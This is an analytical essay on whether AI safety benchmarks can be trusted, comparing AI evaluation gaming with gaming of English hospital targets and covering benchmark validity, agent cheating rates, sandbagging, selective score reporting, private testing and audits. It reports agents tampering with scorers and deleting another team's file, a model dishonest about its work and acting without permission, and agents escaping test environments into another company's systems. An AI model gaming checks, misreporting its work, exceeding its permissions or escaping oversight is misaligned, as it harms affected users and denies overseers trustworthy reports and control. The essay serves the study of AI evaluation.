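Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, put this to a practical test in July 2026. They asked whether a developer choosing a model to work as an agent, meaning one that uses tools and takes actions, could substitute one agent-safety benchmark for another. Eighteen models completed three of the benchmarks. R-Judge asks a model to label records of other agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. A different model came top on each:

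| Model | R-Judge, harmless records recognised | InjecAgent, attacks resisted | AgentHarm, safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst record of recognising harmless behaviour. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the model's limited capability may have improved its score. Limited capability cannot fully explain the result, because Mistral-Nemo did no better on science questions and scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm.

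The audit also contains the best evidence that one safety score can predict another. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of harmful requests that used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this correlation is between two closely related parts of safety. The correlation between AgentHarm and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional office scenarios was only 0.13.

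With so few models, all these correlations are uncertain. The 95 per cent interval around 0.72 ran from 0.17 to 0.97. In an early comparison of seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation among all 18 models was 0.02.

The audit's firmest result needs no correlation. R-Judge's headline measure is F1, which combines precision, the share of the records a model calls unsafe that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of the unsafe records that it catches:

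$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. A program that ignores the record and always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe one, so its recall is 1, and it is right 52.7 per cent of the time, so its precision is 0.527. Its score is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2(0.527)}{1.527} = 0.69$$

Five of the 21 real models with valid results scored lower than this, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. o3-mini recognised 97 per cent of the safe records, yet its F1 was 0.702, barely better than the program's. On balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success on safe and unsafe records, the program scores 0.5 and o3-mini 0.76. The problem comes from reading F1 as a direct measure of how well a model tells safe records from unsafe ones,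 not from anyone gaming R-Judge.

### Definitions, statistics and coverage

Two large reviews suggest that these weaknesses are common. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2 per cent came with a definition of what they measured, but 47.8 per cent of the definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 16.0 per cent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so readers of the rest had little help in telling real differences between models from chance. Just over half offered any evidence of construct validity.

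Bean and colleagues also show how a convenient sample of questions can mislead. Some benchmarks borrow questions from AIME, an American mathematics exam. Students take it without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model can handle larger numbers.

Yu and colleagues' review of 210 safety benchmarks is more about what the benchmarks leave out. It found that 81 per cent tested only for risks that researchers already knew and had specified in advance, and just two benchmarks looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Sixty-eight per cent tested models in isolated single exchanges, although people hold long conversations with models and use them as agents. Only 38 per cent grounded their definitions in an established framework, regulation or social standard, and only 34 per cent identified the risks they left out.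 Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat such counts as indicative, since classifying the benchmarks required judgement.

They also found that 79 per cent of the benchmarks relied mainly on pass or fail rates, which don't measure how much harm a failure does or how often the situation arises. Two models with the same failure rate could therefore do very different amounts of harm. Their own trial benchmark tested chatbots on mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each fell short of a good response 12.5 per cent of the time. After allowing for severity, the extent of each shortfall and the number of teenagers likely to use each product, Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm from gpt-5.6-sol was about 14 times that from claude-sonnet-5, though the usage figures are rough.

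### A cheating rate in Bevan and Hood's categories

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a safety score for 20 models, based on the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8 per cent. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

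Bevan and Hood's categories fit this rate quite well, though the classification is an analogy and not Gray Swan's own:

| Category | What falls into it |
|---|---|
| $\alpha_g$, good measure | How often an agent recognisably cheats in these 25 scenarios |
| $\alpha_i$, imperfect measure | How inclined it is to cheat in other work, especially when more is at stake |
| $\alpha_n$, no usable data | Cheating that no check recognises |
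| $\beta$, outside the measure | Other hazards, such as help with chemical weapons |

Even the first row depends on someone noticing the cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to count cheating in its own evaluations, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. The average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed, just as the ambulance target didn't show how late arrivals were distributed. A model would average 0.8 per cent if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated very occasionally in all 25. The difference would matter a great deal to a company whose work resembled that one scenario.

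People are most likely to read too much into the score in the second row. The headline of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) quotes the view that such cheating "points to larger problems in settings where the stakes are higher". An Anthropic study from August, mentioned in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives this view some support, because models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But the study concerns what training can do to a model, and does not establish that Gray Swan's ranking would hold in higher-stakes work. For this purpose the rate is a tin opener, a prompt for further investigation. A rate of 62.8 per cent is ample reason to investigate a model before giving it access to anything valuable, but a rate of 0.8 per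 cent is much weaker evidence that a model is safe to trust with that access.

Gray Swan uses 16 other benchmarks to measure much of what the cheating rate omits. It lists Gemini 4 Neon's cheating rate of 8.0 per cent beside separate results for chemical and biological misuse, so readers can see that cheating and misuse are different things. English patients who looked only at a trust's star rating did not see separate results like these, and the rating did not indicate the quality of critical care.

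MLCommons, an industry consortium, came closer to a star rating with its AILuminate benchmark. Version 1.0, from December 2024, tested chatbots with thousands of prompts from twelve categories of hazard and converted the share of unacceptable answers into one of five overall grades, from "poor" to "excellent". The grades combined fewer kinds of measure than the stars did. They were also partly relative, since "good" meant that a chatbot gave roughly as many unacceptable answers as a set of reference models, whereas the ambulance target did not depend on how other trusts performed. Each test was a single prompt and reply, so the grade did not cover long conversations or the use of tools, and a chatbot graded "excellent" could still delete another team's files if given access to them.

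## Gaming of AI evaluations, and Bevan and Hood's remedies

English managers gamed their targets because star ratings and jobs depended on them, and AI developers have similar reasons to care about scores. Branford and Kraft (2026) describe in *The Benchmark Trap* how a lab that tops a benchmark gains downloads, citations and public trust. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score highly on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. They add that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in showing that high-risk systems are accurate and secure, and in deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

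Test results can also determine whether a company releases a model. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks unaided but did worse on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI had already paused parts of its work on Astra in August, which may have been the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

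OpenAI's September decision to shelve its newest model looks a little like the decision by St George's, a London trust, to suspend its own transplant programme. But St George's drew attention to its own failures, whereas OpenAI confirmed its decision after the *Journal* had broken the story (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The decision shows how much a developer can lose by failing a safety test. OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models on Gray Swan's tracker. OpenAI may have fixed the underlying fault, or it may have trained the model on the kinds of scenario that such tests use. There is no evidence that it did the second, but either could have produced the low score.

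### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

There seems to be no documented ratchet effect in AI. An AI developer's next target depends mostly on what its rivals achieve, whereas a Soviet director's depended on his own past output. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. A developer that held back there would have lost its place in November 2024, when Google took first place on the 14th, OpenAI took it on the 20th, and Google took it back a day later.

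The closest parallel is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Eriksson and colleagues list it as a concern because researchers have shown that developers can program models to do it, but this does not show that any company has done so. A developer might have a motive if a high capability score brought extra legal duties, though that motive differs from the Soviet director's.

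The threshold effect has no documented counterpart in AI evaluation either, although a developer could stop working on safety once a model meets the company's threshold for release. Such an effect would be hard to detect because a developer releases only a few models a year, whereas each ambulance trust logged enough calls for inspectors to see a spike in the data.

Training towards the kind of task that a benchmark tests is a much closer counterpart to output distortion. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) kept the training budget fixed and varied the share of training data that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70 per cent lifted a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the Arena, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but brought only limited benefits on other tasks. This is a slightly weaker case than the Bristol eye clinic, because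 the experiment doesn't show harm to other tasks. With a fixed budget, though, training on more Arena data leaves less room for training on anything else.

If a developer trains a model on the actual test questions, the model can memorise the answers, and most people would call that cheating. Choosing training examples that resemble the questions breaks no rule and is harder to object to. Branford and Kraft report a widespread belief that developers do this for SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark, with effects similar to memorisation.

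### Publishing the best of many scores

Singh and colleagues also found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. This practice fits none of the three Soviet categories. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Google had ten private versions on the site between January and March of that year, and academic labs had none.

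This inflates scores even if all the versions are equally good. If $N$ versions receive noisy ratings $\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N$ that all have the same expected value, then for any version $k$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\beta_k\big]$$

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model on the Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was luck. A developer who could withdraw the lower score would have benefited from it. If that margin is a 95 per cent interval and the errors are independent and normal, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above the average. Their simulation is less helpful because the paper reports its result inconsistently, as about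 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

Meta's 27 versions were presumably different models, and choosing the best of several is ordinary engineering. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they establish that Meta had an opportunity to gain but not how much it gained. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that most of the people who wrote it worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

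### Models that respond to the test

Only people can game a hospital target, because timing a patient's wait does not change it unless staff act. An AI model, however, may itself respond to a test, whatever its developer intends. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examines an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into another company's systems. It finds that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test would score them.

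An honest developer can therefore still report a misleading score. Bevan and Hood's first condition for avoiding gaming was that most providers are saints or honest triers. In AI, the question is whether the model, as well as the company, fits one of these types.

### Tests that nobody can predict

Bevan and Hood proposed three remedies, which they expected to reduce gaming but not remove it. Applying these remedies to AI is again an analogy.

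Bevan and Hood argued that a regime that fully specifies its targets and measurements "almost invites" gaming. They proposed publishing the procedure beforehand and the details afterwards, but keeping some uncertainty during measurement. Speed cameras work like this, since drivers may know where the cameras are but not which ones are on or what speed triggers them. A lottery can also publish all its rules without revealing the winning numbers.

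*Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, turns a similar idea into a mathematical model but does not cite Bevan and Hood. An evaluator wants AI models that do well on every task that matters to society, and a developer wants a high score. Each knows only some of the tasks, and the developer may know some that the evaluator doesn't.

Suppose the evaluator has tests for whether a model helps with fraud and with hacking, and the developer also knows of a test for whether it manipulates people. If the evaluator publishes a fixed test of fraud and hacking, manipulation cannot affect the score, so the developer has no incentive to work on it. Truong and colleagues prove that, for any published fixed test, there are some tasks and priorities for which the developer's best choice is not the best for society, but they do not prove that this always happens. If reducing help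 with fraud and hacking also reduced manipulation, as work on one capability often improves another, society might lose very little.

Now suppose the evaluator keeps its tests private and scores the model on one of them, drawn at random. The developer doesn't know that the evaluator has no test for manipulation. If it thinks all three are equally likely to come up, it expects a score of

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,s_{\text{fraud}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,s_{\text{hacking}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,s_{\text{manipulation}}$$

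and it gains by improving any of them. The evaluator has given the developer a reason to work on a problem that the evaluator never thought of. But the evaluator still has no measurement of manipulation, so this improves the developer's incentives more than it improves the score as evidence. A hazard that neither of them has thought of gets no weight at all.

The advantage fades with repeated use. Manipulation never comes up, and the developer gradually concludes that it never will. After seeing $m$ tasks, the developer gives a weight of $m/(m+N)$ to what it has seen and $N/(m+N)$ to its original belief, where $N$ is the number of tasks that exist. Truong and colleagues show that the loss to society, compared with the best possible model, is then at most

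$$\text{loss} \le \frac{4Bm}{m+N}$$

where $B$ is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. If there are 1,000 tasks and the evaluator reveals 10 in each round, the developer has seen 50 after five rounds, and the loss is at most $4B \times 50/1050 = 0.19B$. From round 34 the limit is above $B$. The loss can never exceed $B$ anyway, so from then on the formula guarantees nothing.

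The evaluator can slow the leak by using fewer tasks in each round, but the scores then become noisier. For 1,000 tasks, and a model that would pass 80 per cent of the evaluator's tests, the trade-off is roughly this:

| Tasks per round | Standard error of the score | Limit on the loss after 5 rounds | Limit exceeds $B$ from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 points | $0.02B$ | round 334 |
| 10 | 13 points | $0.19B$ | round 34 |
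| 100 | 4 points | $1.33B$ | round 4 |

With 10 tasks a round, a model that deserves 80 per cent could easily score below one that deserves 70.

The limit in the formula can be halved. Let $h$ be the best model's score on a task minus the score of the developer's model. The developer chose the model with the highest expected score under its own beliefs, so under those beliefs $h$ averages zero or less. Since $h$ lies between $-B$ and $B$, and the developer's beliefs differ from society's priorities by at most $m/(m+N)$, the average of $h$ under society's priorities is at most $2Bm/(m+N)$. This new limit exceeds $B$ only from round 101.

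Both versions rest on strong assumptions. The developer knows all $N$ tasks and starts with beliefs that match society's priorities, which it holds as firmly as if it had already seen $N$ tasks. It updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the evaluator always draws from the same distribution. The assumption about starting beliefs is especially generous, because a real developer might guess that the private test resembles the last public one, and would then neglect manipulation from the first round.

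To address the leak, Truong and colleagues drop the last assumption, so that the evaluator keeps looking for what it has missed, for example through users' reports of failures, and adjusts its tests. They simulated this with 400 questions from an existing benchmark, of which the evaluator at first knew only 90. The loss kept growing over 200 rounds without corrections, but peaked and then fell with them. In practice, however, finding and adding tests is slow. HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

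Privacy also has a drawback, because outsiders cannot easily check a test they cannot see. Bevan and Hood proposed publishing the details afterwards, but in Truong and colleagues' model every published task adds to $m$, so an evaluator that does this needs a steady supply of new tasks. Hiding the tasks also does not help with a model that behaves differently whenever it is being tested.

### Auditing the data

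Bevan and Hood also wanted to fill the "audit hole", their term for the lack of systematic independent checks on the data behind the ratings. They suspected that the government was ignoring gaming, since it wanted good figures and had little reason to look for bad ones. They called this a "Nelson's eye" game, after the admiral who put his telescope to his blind eye. Soviet supervisors had knowingly allowed gaming because they depended on the same indicators as the factories they supervised. Bevan and Hood recommended something like the "Office of Performance Data" that Robert Behn had proposed in 2001.

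AI benchmarks have a similar weakness. In December 2024 OpenAI advertised its o3 model partly by citing the model's results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release. According to Branford and Kraft, the organisations had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Branford and Kraft call this a scandal. They give no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check.

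Part of this problem would be easy to fix. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. This would end selective reporting on the Arena, but a developer could still run other tests privately and publish only the flattering results.

According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026), since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission therefore does not have to rely on a developer's own figures. But this power does not guarantee regular testing, and Bevan and Hood criticised English audit as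 "fragmentary and episodic". In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after both had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments. That plan is closer to the English pattern, in which checks often followed a particular problem, than to regular testing.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress, none of which is law. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators who could see every test run, including unpublished ones, could catch selective reporting. OpenAI supports two California bills, one on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

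Audit takes money and staff time, and Bevan and Hood admitted that English public services already "groan under regulation and audit". Auditors also find it difficult to stay independent. Most of the English regulators had only limited independence, which made their assurances less credible. Evaluators who work inside a company would depend on its staff for access and explanations, and might come to share the staff's views.

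### Sending someone to look

Bevan and Hood's last proposal was face-to-face scrutiny, including random visits. Physical inspections had produced some of the evidence of gaming in England. They also cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors got a useful tip-off from staff on nearly every visit. Staff at the Bristol heart unit were distressed by what was happening there, so a visit might have revealed problems that statistics alone did not.

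Bevan and Hood used the case of Harold Shipman, the family doctor who murdered his patients, to show the limits of statistics. The public inquiry recommended a way of monitoring deaths that, applied to old records, would have identified him in 1988. They thought it would probably have failed in practice, because Shipman would have kept below the threshold if he had known it, and many innocent doctors would have come under suspicion. A check that finds misbehaviour in old records of AI models could fail in the same way once developers know that regulators will use it. Personal contact doesn't guarantee detection either, since Shipman's patients met him face to face.

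The AI counterpart of a visit is qualitative evaluation, in which people question a model, judge its answers or try to make it misbehave. Eriksson and colleagues distinguish this from automated benchmarks. Their review draws on about 100 publications that criticise the benchmarks, but leaves out criticism of qualitative methods. It is therefore stronger evidence that scores alone are not enough than that human evaluators do better.

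There is some reason to think they would notice different things. In 2026 OpenAI reported that a new model, once in use inside the company, behaved in ways its earlier tests had not revealed. Some of its actions looked harmless individually and worrying only as a sequence, which a person reading the whole record might notice. Inspectors could also talk to staff. According to Zeff, OpenAI researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra during internal testing, and people in their position could tip off an inspector, as nursing home staff did.

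A random visit to a hospital samples its ordinary work. For an AI model, the equivalent would be picking records of real use at random and reading them in full. The model would also have fewer signs of a test to respond to. But reading the records would intrude on users' privacy, and two inspectors might judge the same record differently, so the results would be hard to compare between models. Random inspection would also miss rare faults. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 1,000, an inspector who reads 100 sessions has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, and would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance.
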